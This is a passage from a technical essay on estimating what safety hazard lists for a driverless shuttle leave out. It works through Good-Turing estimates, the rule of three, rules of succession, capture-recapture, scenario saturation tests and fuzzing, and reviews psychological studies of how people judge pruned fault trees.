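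Dawid and colleagues acknowledge a serious objection to their own argument, that a failed search is also evidence that the problem is hard. Suppose a search misses omissions on the shuttle's route 10% of the time if they are easy to find and 70% of the time if they are hard to find. The engineers give each possibility a probability of one half and again start with a credence in completeness of 0.2. After a search finds nothing, their credence in completeness rises from 0.2 to 0.38, but their credence that omissions are hard to find also rises, from 0.50 to 0.73.

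The hypothesis that omissions are hard to find gained 23 percentage points and completeness gained 18, but completeness gained more proportionally, because its probability nearly doubled. Dawid and colleagues note that, in general, the comparison depends on both the numbers and the measure of confirmation.

The second assumption is also doubtful for streets. A busy junction has more conditions to list than a fenced lane, and its noise and variety probably make any single omission harder to notice. An empty search is still not evidence against completeness, since a complete list always produces one. But the complexity that makes gaps likely may also make *m* high, so engineers who base *m* on their experience with simple routes will be too confident on complicated ones.

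The values of *p* and *m* have to be estimated. For science, Dawid and colleagues suggest looking at the record of similar theories in the same research programme. If those theories repeatedly made successful predictions, there were probably few alternatives to them, and there may be few alternatives to the new one. Dawid and colleagues call this argument informal and only a partial justification. A safety team could likewise estimate *p* from what was later learned about similar lists, and *m* from measurements of how much hazard-analysis teams miss. Ruhmkorff's cathedral argument also relies on *m* being small, as a result of generations of open criticism.

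Someone who agrees with Marko and colleagues that every list has gaps starts with *p* equal to zero, and no search will change that. But a search that finds nothing may still lower her estimate of how much is missing. Dawid and colleagues show that if an observation becomes less likely as the number of alternatives grows, it lowers the expected number of alternatives, provided the expected number was finite to begin with.

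Even a good search reduces the reserve only modestly. If a search misses a real gap 10% of the time, finding nothing cuts the probability of a gap from 0.80 to 0.29. If any conditions still unlisted are as frequent and dangerous as before, the expected reserve falls to about 36% of its original value. A reserve that started at one in a million per trip would still be more than 350 times the shuttle's proved figure. The true reduction may be larger, because a search is more likely to find common conditions than rare ones, but the engineers would need records of what the shuttle meets in use to know how much larger.

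## Statistical estimates of what has not yet been seen

Records of use can show roughly how often unlisted conditions occur, even when nobody can say what they are. The basic method comes from wartime codebreaking. The German navy's Enigma cipher machine used a three-letter sequence as part of its key, which operators chose from a book listing all such sequences in random order. An operator who simply opened the book was likely to land on an entry someone had used before, such as one at the top of a page where the binding was creased. According to McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, Alan Turing wanted to use a sample of earlier entries to estimate the chance that the next one was among them. His colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

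### Counting the conditions that appeared once

Suppose the shuttle's engineers log every relevant condition that is missing from their list, and add it to the list as soon as it appears. After 10,000 trips, 12 of these additions have appeared on exactly one trip each, and the others on several. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the missing mass is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once, divided by the number of observations:

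12 / 10,000 = 0.0012.

On this estimate, about one trip in 830 will meet a condition not yet on the list. If one in 100 of those trips ends in an injury, as in the earlier example, the reserve should be 12 in a million per trip, or 12,000 times the proved figure.

The method works because any one of the 10,000 trips can be treated as if it had not happened yet. That trip would be a surprise only if it met a condition that none of the other 9,999 met. Assuming that no trip met two of the 12 conditions, this is true of 12 trips. So 12 in 10,000 trips would each have surprised an engineer who had seen all the others.

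The algebra is short. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that a trip meets condition *i*, and let *n* be the number of trips. The condition stays unseen with probability (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ, and if it does, it adds *p*ᵢ to the missing mass. The expected missing mass is therefore

Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ.

The condition appears exactly once with probability *np*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all conditions and dividing by *n* gives the expected value of the estimate:

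Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

The two sums differ only by a factor of (1 − *p*ᵢ) in each term, and this factor is close to 1 for a rare condition. McAllester and Schapire prove that the estimate is too high on average, by at most 1/*n*.

Their proof assumes that each observation belongs to one kind, as each word in a text does, but several new conditions can occur on a single trip. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) covers this case. The sum then estimates the expected number of new conditions on the next trip. That number is never smaller than the chance of meeting at least one, so the sum is still a cautious estimate of *c*, the unlisted-condition rate. The engineers can also ignore rain and the other conditions on their original list, because *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) applies the estimate to any chosen set of "interesting" items.

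### How far off the estimate could be

The estimate is right on average over many possible samples, but the engineers have only one. McAllester and Schapire prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the missing mass is no larger than

*G* + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ) / *n*),

where *G* is the Good-Turing estimate. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(3/δ) is about 4.09. With 10,000 trips the square root is about 0.0202, and multiplying it by 4.56 gives 0.092. The upper bound is therefore about 0.093, or one trip in 11, which is 78 times the estimate.

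Nearly all of this bound comes from the second term, which does not depend on the 12 conditions. That term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trips, so the engineers would need about 59 million trips to bring it down to 0.0012, which would take 81 years at 2,000 trips a day.

The bound is so loose partly because it has to hold for every possible set of frequencies. Typical errors are smaller, even in bad cases. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that for the least favourable frequencies, the estimate's mean squared error is between 0.608/*n* and 0.617/*n*. With 10,000 trips, the typical error is then just under 0.008, still more than six times the estimate.

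The estimate is much better if we assume that the conditions are rare and occur independently of one another. Its typical error is then about √(*s*₁ + 2*s*₂)/*n*, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the numbers of conditions that appeared once and twice. With *s*₁ = 12, *s*₂ = 4 and *n* = 10,000, the error is √20/10,000, or about 0.00045. An engineer who accepts those assumptions can trust the estimate to within a factor of two or so, but the data do not prove them.

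Safety engineers also care about the ratio between an estimate and the true rate, since one in a million is very different from one in 10,000 even though both are close to zero. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that, without assumptions about the frequencies, no estimator of the missing mass is guaranteed to bring this ratio close to one as the sample grows. Suppose that only one condition is missing from the shuttle's list, and one trip in 100,000 meets it. After 10,000 trips it has probably not appeared, so the estimate is zero when the true rate is one in 100,000. If it has appeared once, the estimate is one in 10,000, but the condition is now on the list and the true rate is zero. The estimate is wrong in both cases, although its average over many samples is correct.

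### When nothing new has appeared

If 1,000 trips pass without an unlisted condition, the Good-Turing estimate is zero, but surprises are still possible. The *rule of three* gives an upper limit on *c*, the chance of a surprise per trip. Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, derives it from the probability of *n* trips without a surprise, which is (1 − *c*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *c* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, or almost exactly 3/*n*. After 1,000 trips without a surprise, the 95% upper limit is therefore about 3 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher than the limit, a run this long without a surprise would happen less than one time in 20.

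By the same arithmetic, road tests must cover long distances. The University of York gives the example of a claim, based on German crash statistics, that a vehicle averages 3.85 million km between collisions. To support it with 95% confidence, testers would have to drive 11.6 million km without a collision, about three times the claimed average. For the shuttle, the proved figure accounts for at least half of the risk only if *c* is no more than about one in ten million. Showing this by the rule of three would take 30 million clean trips, or 41 years.

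To calculate the probability of a surprise on the next trip, which the rule of three does not give, the engineers need a prior for *c*. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. His *rule of succession* gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next observation will be an exception after *n* observations without one. After 1,000 trips without an exception, that is 1 in 1,002.

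Laplace's prior gives the hypothesis "there will never be a surprise" a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, describe how the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane avoided this in 1932. He gave the hypothesis a prior of one half and spread the other half evenly over all the rates. If there are never any surprises, a clean run is certain. Otherwise, its probability, averaged over the possible rates, is 1/(*n* + 1). Bayes' rule then leaves a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) that surprises can happen at all, and if they can, Laplace's rule contributes another factor of 1/(*n* + 2). After 1,000 clean trips, the chance of a surprise on the next one is

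1/1,002², or about one in a million.

If the prior for "no surprises ever" is *P* instead of one half, the chance is (1 − *P*) / [(*n* + 2)(*nP* + 1)]. The next table applies this to the same 1,000 clean trips, and assumes as before that one in 100 trips with an unlisted condition ends in an injury:

| Prior for "no surprises ever" | Chance of a surprise on the next trip | Reserve as a multiple of the proved figure |
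|---|---|---|
| 0 (Laplace) | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 2,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 11,000 | 900 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 112,000 | 89 |
| 0.5 (Haldane) | 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 9 million | 1.1 |

Several critics thought Laplace's answer too pessimistic. Over the next 1,001 trips, his rule gives an even chance of at least one surprise, compared with 0.05% under Haldane's. The statistician Harold Jeffreys complained that Laplace's rule "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". In 1847, Augustus De Morgan had suggested that the rule gives only a minimum level of confidence, and that other knowledge, such as the belief that nature follows uniform laws, can raise it.

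That is a good reason to give a proposed law of physics a positive prior, but a busy street is less orderly. Anyone who agrees with Marko and colleagues that a complete list is impossible has to use the top row. One of the lower rows might be appropriate for a fenced lane.

Haldane's result also depends on the alternative he compared with "no surprises ever". That alternative spreads its probability evenly over all rates of surprise, so it gives a one-half chance that most trips meet an unlisted condition, which a single clean day would refute. A more realistic alternative makes a large difference. Wagenmakers and colleagues give a more general formula, which can represent an engineer who expects a surprise on about one in 10,000 trips if surprises happen at all. If she also gives "no surprises ever" a prior probability of one half, 1,000 clean trips raise it only to 52%, and she should put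 the chance of a surprise on the next trip at about 1 in 23,000. An assessor who cannot defend one prior over another could instead look for the most cautious figure consistent with the partial confidence she has.

### One common gap or many rare ones

The missing mass is a total, so it does not distinguish one fairly common unseen condition from many very rare ones. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* and instead estimate the probability of the most common unseen kind. For the shuttle, a missing mass of one in 1,000 might come from a single condition that the fleet meets about twice a day, which the engineers would soon find. It might also come from a thousand conditions, each of which the fleet meets once every 500 days, and the engineers would still be adding those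 to the list years later.

A limit on the frequency of the most common unseen kind is much tighter than a limit on the combined frequency of all unseen kinds. Painsky derives a limit for the most common unseen kind that does not grow with the number of possible kinds. It is meant for cases such as a 2006 report on new cancers in New Zealand, which covered 75 types. Among Māori females under 30, there were 58 new cases, of only 37 types. His formula gives a 95% limit of about 9% on the long-run share of cases that any one of the other 38 types could account for.

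With 10,000 trips, the same formula gives an upper limit of about one trip in 1,000 for how often any single unseen condition occurs, if each trip has at most one. The limit for all unseen conditions together was one trip in 11. The shuttle's engineers can therefore be fairly confident that they have not missed anything common, but they still don't know much about how often something rare will occur.

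Colombi and colleagues allow each observation to show several kinds at once, as a single trip can show several conditions. If there are at most *M* possible kinds, a simple 95% upper limit on the probability of the most common unseen kind is ln(*M*/0.05)/*n* after *n* observations. They propose that researchers keep sampling until such a limit falls below a threshold chosen in advance. With 1,000 possible conditions and a threshold of one in 10,000, the fleet could stop after about 99,000 trips, or 50 days. But the engineers have to know *M*. If *M* might be infinite, Colombi and colleagues prove that a useful limit cannot depend on the number of trips alone. It also has to use the counts of what appeared, and the average number of conditions per trip has to be finite.

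### Two teams and the hazards both missed

Before the shuttle makes any trips, engineers can also ask two teams to list its hazards separately, then use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many hazards both teams missed. This method, *capture-recapture*, comes from counting animals. Ecologists mark and release the fish in one catch, then check what proportion of a second catch is marked.

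Suppose that one team lists 40 hazards, the other lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40, or half. If it was equally good at finding the rest, its 30 hazards are half of all there are, so the total is

40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, leaving about 10 that neither team found. In the notation used earlier for missing conditions, *N* is 60 and *d*, the proportion found, is 83%. Colombi and colleagues mention that programmers have used a related approach, recapture debugging, to decide when the bugs likely to remain no longer justify the cost of further testing.

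The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. If the teams had found 18 hazards in common instead of 20, the estimated total would have been 67 and the estimated number missed about 15.

The calculation also assumes that a hazard found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. But hazards that are easy for one team to think of are usually easy for the other. Suppose there are 20 obvious hazards, which any team would list, and 200 obscure ones. The first team lists all the obvious hazards and 20 obscure ones, and the second lists all the obvious ones and 10 obscure ones. If the teams find their obscure hazards at random, there is about a one in three chance that the two lists share none of them. The figures would then be 40, 30 and 20, as before, but both teams would have missed 170 hazards instead of the estimated 10. Experiments can measure how much real teams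 overlap, though a large overlap may mean either that little is missing or that both teams think alike.

Even a correct count of the missing hazards does not show how often they arise.

### Saturation tests for driving scenarios

Developers of automated vehicles sort recorded driving into scenario types, such as "lane change", "cut-in" and "emergency braking", and test the vehicle in each. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, propose a rule for deciding when the recordings contain every type. They treat this as a *coupon collector's problem*, such as working out how many packets a child must buy to complete a set of football stickers when some are rarer than others.

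One method starts with the observed frequency of each known type of scenario and adds an imaginary undiscovered type with a chosen probability. A computer then draws scenarios at random until it has drawn every type, and repeats this many times to find how many draws are enough in 95% or 99% of cases. If the developers have recorded more scenarios than that, and none was of a new type, they can stop recording.

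Hauer and colleagues tried the method on four sets of frequencies. They invented three and based the fourth, which covered six types of city driving, on real recordings. One invented set represented 50,000 recorded motorway scenarios of 45 types. The method required 46,561 scenarios at the 99% level for an undiscovered type with a probability of one in 10,000, so the 50,000 were enough. It required 512,982 for a type with a probability of one in 100,000, so more recordings would have been needed.

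When the undiscovered type is much rarer than all the known ones, the simulation mostly reproduces the rule of three. For a probability of one in 1,000 at the 95% level, it required 2,991, 3,001 and 3,063 scenarios for three of the sets, and the rule gives about 3,000. The remaining set required 46,007 because it contained known types as rare as one in 10,000, and the simulation ran until these appeared again. This seems unnecessary, since the developers had already seen them.

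Hauer and colleagues conclude from the motorway example that, with a probability of 99%, no undiscovered type occurs as often as once in 10,000 scenarios. Their calculation supports only the weaker claim that, if there were such a type, the drivers would have had a 99% chance of recording it. The probability that there is none also depends on a prior, as it did for Laplace and Haldane.

Rare types can also add up. Suppose the motorway has 1,000 further types, each with a probability of one in 100,000. In 50,000 scenarios, the drivers would record about 390 of them and miss about 610. Every missing type is rarer than the threshold of one in 10,000, but together they make up 0.6% of all scenarios. The Good-Turing estimate would be close to this total, because about 300 types would have appeared exactly once, and 300/50,000 is 0.6%.

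The result also depends on how finely the developers divide the traffic into types. If they split "cut-in" into ten narrower types, each will be about ten times rarer on average, and they will need roughly ten times as much driving to be confident of having seen them all. With broad types they can finish sooner, but a broad type may include a dangerous variation that nobody tested. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) ask the related question of whether the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the operational design domain, though that domain is itself a list and may omit conditions such as smoke.

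### Software testing as species discovery

Software testers can collect far more data than a shuttle fleet provides. A *fuzzer* is a program that feeds huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to another program to look for faults. If it finds none in a week, the testers still have no proof that the program is sound. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, suggests treating their problem like that of ecologists who have spent a week catching insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they have missed.

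An input corresponds to an insect, and its species might be the path it takes through the program's code. The Good-Turing estimate then gives the chance that the next input will take a path no earlier input has taken. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that this is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error, if the fuzzer has found none so far, because new species include harmless inputs as well as any that expose errors. The shuttle's engineers could likewise log every unfamiliar event, including harmless ones, to estimate an upper bound on the rate of dangerous ones before any has occurred.

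Böhme tested the estimates on six security-critical programs, with a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing. The fuzzer favoured inputs similar to those that had already led to something new, so its choices violated the independence assumption behind the estimates. He found that the estimates still had reasonably low bias and improved as the number of inputs grew.

He gives the example of a client who wants the chance of finding a vulnerability with the next input to be at most one in 100 million. By the rule of three, this takes about 300 million inputs without a failure. Google's fuzzing service was then generating about ten trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects. If these were split equally among 50 projects, each would receive 300 million inputs in just over two minutes. The shuttle fleet would need about 400 years to make 300 million trips.

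Statisticians have continued to improve the estimate itself. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, show that Good-Turing is the first term of a longer series,

*f*₁/*n* − *f*₂/C(*n*, 2) + *f*₃/C(*n*, 3) − …,

where *f*ₖ is the expected number of kinds that appear exactly *k* times and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* observations. With four conditions that appeared twice in 10,000 trips, the second term is less than one ten-millionth, so it hardly affects the shuttle's 0.0012. The full series has almost no bias but varies too much from sample to sample to be practical. Lee and Böhme therefore wrote a program that searches for a better formula for each sample. Its mean squared error was about 80% of Good-Turing's, and it did better in over 96% of runs when there were at least as many observations as kinds. A 20%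 cut in the mean squared error reduces the typical error by about 11%, which is useful but small beside the 78-fold gap between the shuttle's estimate and its upper bound.

### What the estimates assume

All the estimates from records of use assume that future trips will resemble past ones. The fleet makes 10,000 trips in five days, and if those days are in July, the engineers will not see ice or fallen leaves. Hauer and colleagues make the same point about drivers who keep collecting data in flat country and never in the mountains.

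Running the fleet for longer covers more of the seasons, but streets also change over time, and no street stays the same for the 41 or 81 years that the strictest calculations require. Marko and colleagues mention new traffic signs and rules among the reasons makers will have to keep updating automated vehicles. The University of York notes that the count of test kilometres has to start again after any change to the vehicle's function or its environment.

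Trips are not independent either, because one event can affect many of them. Suppose that, in addition to the 12 conditions that appeared once, smoke from a fire affected 40 trips on a single afternoon. The Good-Turing estimate stays at 0.0012, because it counts only conditions that appeared once. But an engineer who had seen only the other four days would have found all 40 trips surprising. If she left out one day at a time instead of one trip at a time, she would find that 52 of the 10,000 trips involved a condition that appeared on no other day, and the estimate would rise to 0.0052.

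Somebody also has to notice that a condition is new. If reviewers recognise only one in four occurrences of unlisted conditions, and are equally likely to miss any kind, the true rate is four times the estimate, or 0.0048 instead of 0.0012. Conditions that nobody can recognise, such as smoke that no sensor records, do not affect the estimate, however common they are. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the Good-Turing method to observations that count as new when they are far enough from all earlier ones. A computer could then flag new conditions without a person sorting them into kinds, but it would measure distance only in the attributes that somebody chose to record.

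The estimate can also be too high. Colombi and colleagues describe how errors in genetic sequencing create many spurious rare species. If eight of the shuttle's 12 conditions were sensor faults, the correct estimate would be 0.0004. In their simulations, stopping rules based on the most common unseen kind were less affected by such errors than rules based on the missing mass.

An attacker chooses conditions deliberately. A painted pattern that confuses the camera might occur by chance once in a billion trips, but someone who knows about it can paint it on the route tomorrow. Böhme's guarantee has the same limit because it concerns the chance that the fuzzer finds a vulnerability, and a determined hacker searches differently. He recalls that in July 2017 a hacker stole $31 million from the blockchain platform Ethereum by exploiting a flaw in the implementation of a protocol that had passed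 formal verification.

Finally, the Good-Turing estimate gives every condition the same weight, so a carrier bag blowing across the road counts as much as a collapsed wall. The engineers can estimate the reserve directly by adding up the probability of injury for each condition that appeared once and dividing by the number of trips. If each of the 12 conditions has a one in 10,000 chance of injuring someone, the reserve is about one in 8 million per trip. If 11 are that mild and the other injures someone half the time, the reserve is about one in 20,000, more than 400 times as high. Almost all of that figure comes from one condition, which might easily not have appeared in another five days of trips.

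## Experiments on how people judge what a list leaves out

Before the shuttle has carried passengers, its engineers have no records of use to estimate the unlisted-condition rate from, so they may have to rely on judgement. Psychologists have tested this kind of judgement by removing known entries from a list and asking people how much of the problem the remaining entries cover.

### The car that fails to start

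A *fault tree* is a diagram that starts with a failure and branches into its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees to estimate how likely complex systems are to fail. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used a failure that most people know something about, a car that will not start. The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch covered "all other problems".

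*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reprints the instructions and the results. Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the car would not start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch had caused. Ninety-three college students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a pruned tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. All three groups read in the instructions that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

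Students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of delays to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "all other problems", a total of 46.8%. Other students saw a tree without the first three branches. If they had allowed for the missing branches, they would have attributed about 46.8% of delays to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14.0%.

The psychologists repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen saw the full tree, and 16 saw the one without starting, ignition and mischief. The last column of this table shows what people would have answered if they had forgotten the missing branches altogether and kept the others in the same proportions as in the full tree:

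| Participants and missing branches | Share given to "all other problems" | Share needed to cover the missing branches | Share if people forgot the missing branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 12.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% | 16.7% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 9.7% |

The students in the top row answered almost exactly as if a faulty starter or ignition could not keep a car from starting. Ignoring those branches would have raised the battery's share from 26.4% to 43.2%, which is the share they gave it.

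Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the deletions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics gave "all other problems" about half of what they should have, while students with the same tree gave it less than a third. But only 29 mechanics took part, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

In a further study, the psychologists replicated the result with a new question. People who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures of all kinds less likely than people who saw the full tree did. This is more worrying for safety, because a safety case depends on the total probability of harm. An engineer with a short list of hazards may think an accident is less likely because the list is short.

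The shares needed to cover the missing branches come from other participants' estimates, not from repair records. Those estimates varied. Among people who saw the full tree, for instance, students attributed 26% of delays to the battery and mechanics attributed 41%. The experiments therefore do not show what share of real failures "all other problems" deserved. But the groups that gave 14.0% and 46.8% were judging the same set of causes, and the main difference between them was which causes they saw listed.

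### Three explanations

Slovic and colleagues explain the result by *availability*, the tendency to judge an event likely if examples of it are easy to recall or imagine. The word "battery" reminds people of flat batteries, whereas "all other problems" does not remind them of anything in particular. They also cite Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that people managing land on flood plains tended not to worry about losses larger than those from recent floods. Kates thought flood control was hard to improve largely because people could not imagine floods that had never occurred.

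Availability also distorts estimates for risks that are on the list. In one of the group's other studies, participants judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death in the United States as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many people. Two American newspapers showed a similar bias, running about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. An engineer who learns about accidents from the news may likewise list both a dramatic hazard and a dull one but underestimate the dull one.

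The participants may have had better reasons for their answers. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested two other explanations alongside availability. The first was credibility. People might assume that whoever drew the tree had included every major cause, so that only minor ones could be missing. The second was ambiguity, since a cause may fit more than one branch. If the tree had no branch for the starting system, someone might count a corroded cable between the battery and the starter motor under "battery" without making a mistake.

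To test credibility, Russo and Kolzow varied how believable their cover story was. Participants had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree should contain, but credibility explained none of the underestimate. To isolate availability, Russo and Kolzow separately observed which causes people could generate, and to measure ambiguity, they observed how people sorted causes into categories. They concluded that biased availability broadly threatens estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguity makes the problem worse when a tree's designers cannot eliminate it.

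An engineer writing a safety list for a shuttle might treat smoke as a kind of fog. This does no harm if the shuttle responds to poor visibility, whatever the cause. But if the shuttle recognises fog with a humidity sensor, the engineer will wrongly believe that the list covers smoke.

How hard it feels to think of reasons also influences people's estimates. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports four experiments on pruned lists of faults. People who generated more reasons for a failure gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people who generated fewer. Thinking of many reasons felt harder, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few other problems existed. Participants who knew little about the subject relied on this feeling, while those who knew more relied on the reasons they had recalled.

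This could mislead a team during a brainstorming session. As Dawid and colleagues showed for scientific theories, failing to find anything can be evidence that little remains. But an inexperienced team asked to name 20 further hazards will find the task harder than one asked for five, whatever the street is like. The team asked for 20 may find more new hazards and still conclude from the difficulty that fewer are left.

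### Support theory

In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed *support theory*, a general account of errors like these. They suggested that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description *A* has a degree of support *s*(*A*), which depends on the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. When people judge whether *A* or its alternative *B* is true, the probability they give *A* is

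P(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / [*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)].

Suppose somebody *unpacks* the description *A* into two separate parts, *A*₁ and *A*₂, which together cover the same events. The theory assumes that

*s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*₁) + *s*(*A*₂),

because naming the parts tends to bring more evidence to mind. The fraction above grows as the support for *A* grows, so unpacking *A* raises its judged probability or leaves it the same. In probability theory it would always stay the same, since the probability of *A* must equal the sum of the probabilities of its separate parts.

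The fault-tree results give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose each branch's support equals its percentage in the full tree and does not change when other branches are removed. The battery, fuel and engine branches then have a combined support of 53.3. Students who saw only these branches and "all other problems" gave the latter 14.0%, which implies a support of about 8.7. In the full tree, which listed the starting system, ignition and mischief separately, the same set of causes had a support of 46.8. "All other problems" accounted for 7.8 of that, so absorbing the three removed branches raised its support by less than one unit. For the mechanics, the same causes had a support of about 15 when packed into "all other problems" and about 44 when unpacked.

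The effect also applies to branches that stay on the tree. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people thought a branch more important when it appeared as two separate branches. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects. Asking for a separate estimate of each part of a category may therefore be more useful than writing a longer description of the category.

A typical hazard analysis unpacks only the hazards it lists. Engineers may divide these into hundreds of lines and leave everything else in a single line, if they mention it at all. According to support theory, each further division of the listed hazards tends to reduce the share of the probability that people intuitively give to the rest, even if it adds no new hazard.

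### Attempts to correct the error

An assessor could try to correct this by unpacking the reserve. She could ask separately about other weather, other road users, other objects, deliberate attacks and changes to the street. The separate estimates would probably add up to more than a single figure for "other conditions". But the total would depend partly on how many parts she chose, and she cannot learn the right number from support theory or the fault-tree experiments.

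Her estimate could also be too high. Slovic and colleagues warn that discussing an improbable danger may make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. Their example is the scientists who publicly raised the remote risk that recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different sources, might create and release dangerous organisms. The debate became heated, many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and leading researchers quickly regretted raising them.

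The group also tried to correct overconfidence by teaching people about probability. In the original experiment, 66 people chose which of two causes of death was more frequent and gave the odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, 81% at 1,000 to 1, and 90% at a million to 1. Another 40 people first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability, odds and how to match their confidence to their accuracy. They gave odds of 50 to 1 or more for about a third of the questions, compared with more than half in the original group. But they were right on only 83% of those questions, although such odds imply being right at least 98% of the time.

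Many participants believed the odds they gave. The psychologists offered them a bet that would pay off only for people who were not overconfident. Most were eager to take it, and they lost sizeable sums, which the psychologists later returned.

These results are a reason to be cautious when an engineer is nearly certain that a list is complete. Suppose she puts the odds at 1,000 to 1. If she is only as accurate as the original group was at those odds, the chance that something is missing is 19%, not 0.1%. The comparison is loose, because the participants chose between two answers and could have been right half the time by guessing. Their questions were also about published statistics, whereas nobody can look up whether a safety list is complete.

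### What experts can recognise

In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate than others, but they still did not fully allow for the missing categories. The same was true of the mechanics.

Slovic and colleagues also describe a test of seven internationally known geotechnical engineers. Each predicted the height at which an embankment's clay foundation would fail, and gave a range intended to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128. But they were all judging the same clay, so one shared mistake could have misled all of them. A regulator who asks seven similar experts whether a list is complete also runs the risk that they share a mistake.

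Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, uses psychological research to explain why experts have difficulty noticing omissions. An expert checking a fault tree probably looks for cues that something is wrong, which people do well, but a missing branch may not provide any. Experts can notice it if they have learned which branches people often leave out of similar trees. Otherwise they have to guess from past experience how likely an omission is.

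Strigini argues that people can become expert in such judgements only if they have seen a large and fair sample of similar problems, learned the right answers, and had information relevant to solving them. A mechanic can meet these conditions, because after a repair it is usually clear why the car would not start. They are much harder to meet for someone who judges whether hazard lists for driverless shuttles are complete. There may be few such lists to learn from, and years may pass before anybody discovers what one left out.

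When a product needs to be extremely reliable, Strigini would trust an expert who predicts it will fall short more than one who predicts it will succeed, because the first is more likely to have seen failures of that kind. The same applies to claims that a list is complete, since an engineer may have seen many lists turn out to have gaps but has probably never seen one that she could know had none. Strigini acknowledges that he chose sources with a pessimistic view of human judgement, and that psychologists disagree about how well people reason intuitively about statistics. He uses the experiments mainly as counterexamples to the idea that we can generally trust such reasoning, and a few clear failures are enough for that.

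### How hazard workshops can fail

Engineers usually search for hazards in teams and follow a method. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), for example, they go through a design section by section, using prompt words to think of ways it could depart from its intended operation. The participants in the fault-tree experiments had no such method, so a team that follows one may allow for omissions better than they did.

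In *Risk Assessing the Risk Identification Process*, Turner (2019) divided a typical workshop of this kind into 25 steps, from defining its scope to documenting the results, and identified about 40 ways people could get them wrong. The most common was an incorrect diagnosis, and many others involved information that people failed to obtain, misunderstood or did not pass on. This was a desk study based on a general model, and Turner did not estimate how likely or serious each failure was. It therefore gives reasons why a team might miss a hazard, but does not show what proportion of hazards teams miss.

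Turner points out that some steps recur hundreds or thousands of times in one study, so a small chance of error matters. Suppose a team repeats a step 500 times, with an independent 1% chance of missing a hazard each time. It will miss five hazards on average, and its chance of missing none is less than 1%.

Teams normally record only the hazards they consider credible. If the shuttle's engineers discussed ice and dismissed it, their records might not mention it, and a later reviewer could not tell whether they had rejected it or never thought of it. The engineers could avoid this by keeping a list of rejected hazards with their reasons. That would help a reviewer find risks the team had underestimated, but not conditions it had never thought of.

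A study can also miss hazards that arise between two of its parts. Turner recommends examining each boundary twice, once from each side, and considering how causes on one side could have consequences on the other. If one team studied the road surface and another studied the camera, both would have to ask how the surface could affect the camera. They might then find the headlamps reflected in wet asphalt, which either team could miss by studying only its own part.

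To measure how much workshops miss, researchers could ask several teams to analyse the same system and compare their lists. The proportion each team found would depend on what the researchers used as the full set of hazards. In the earlier capture-recapture example, one team found 80% of the hazards on the two teams' combined list, but only 18% of the total if there were really 220. Comparing teams can therefore show that a list is incomplete, but it overstates the proportion each team found unless the combined list is complete.

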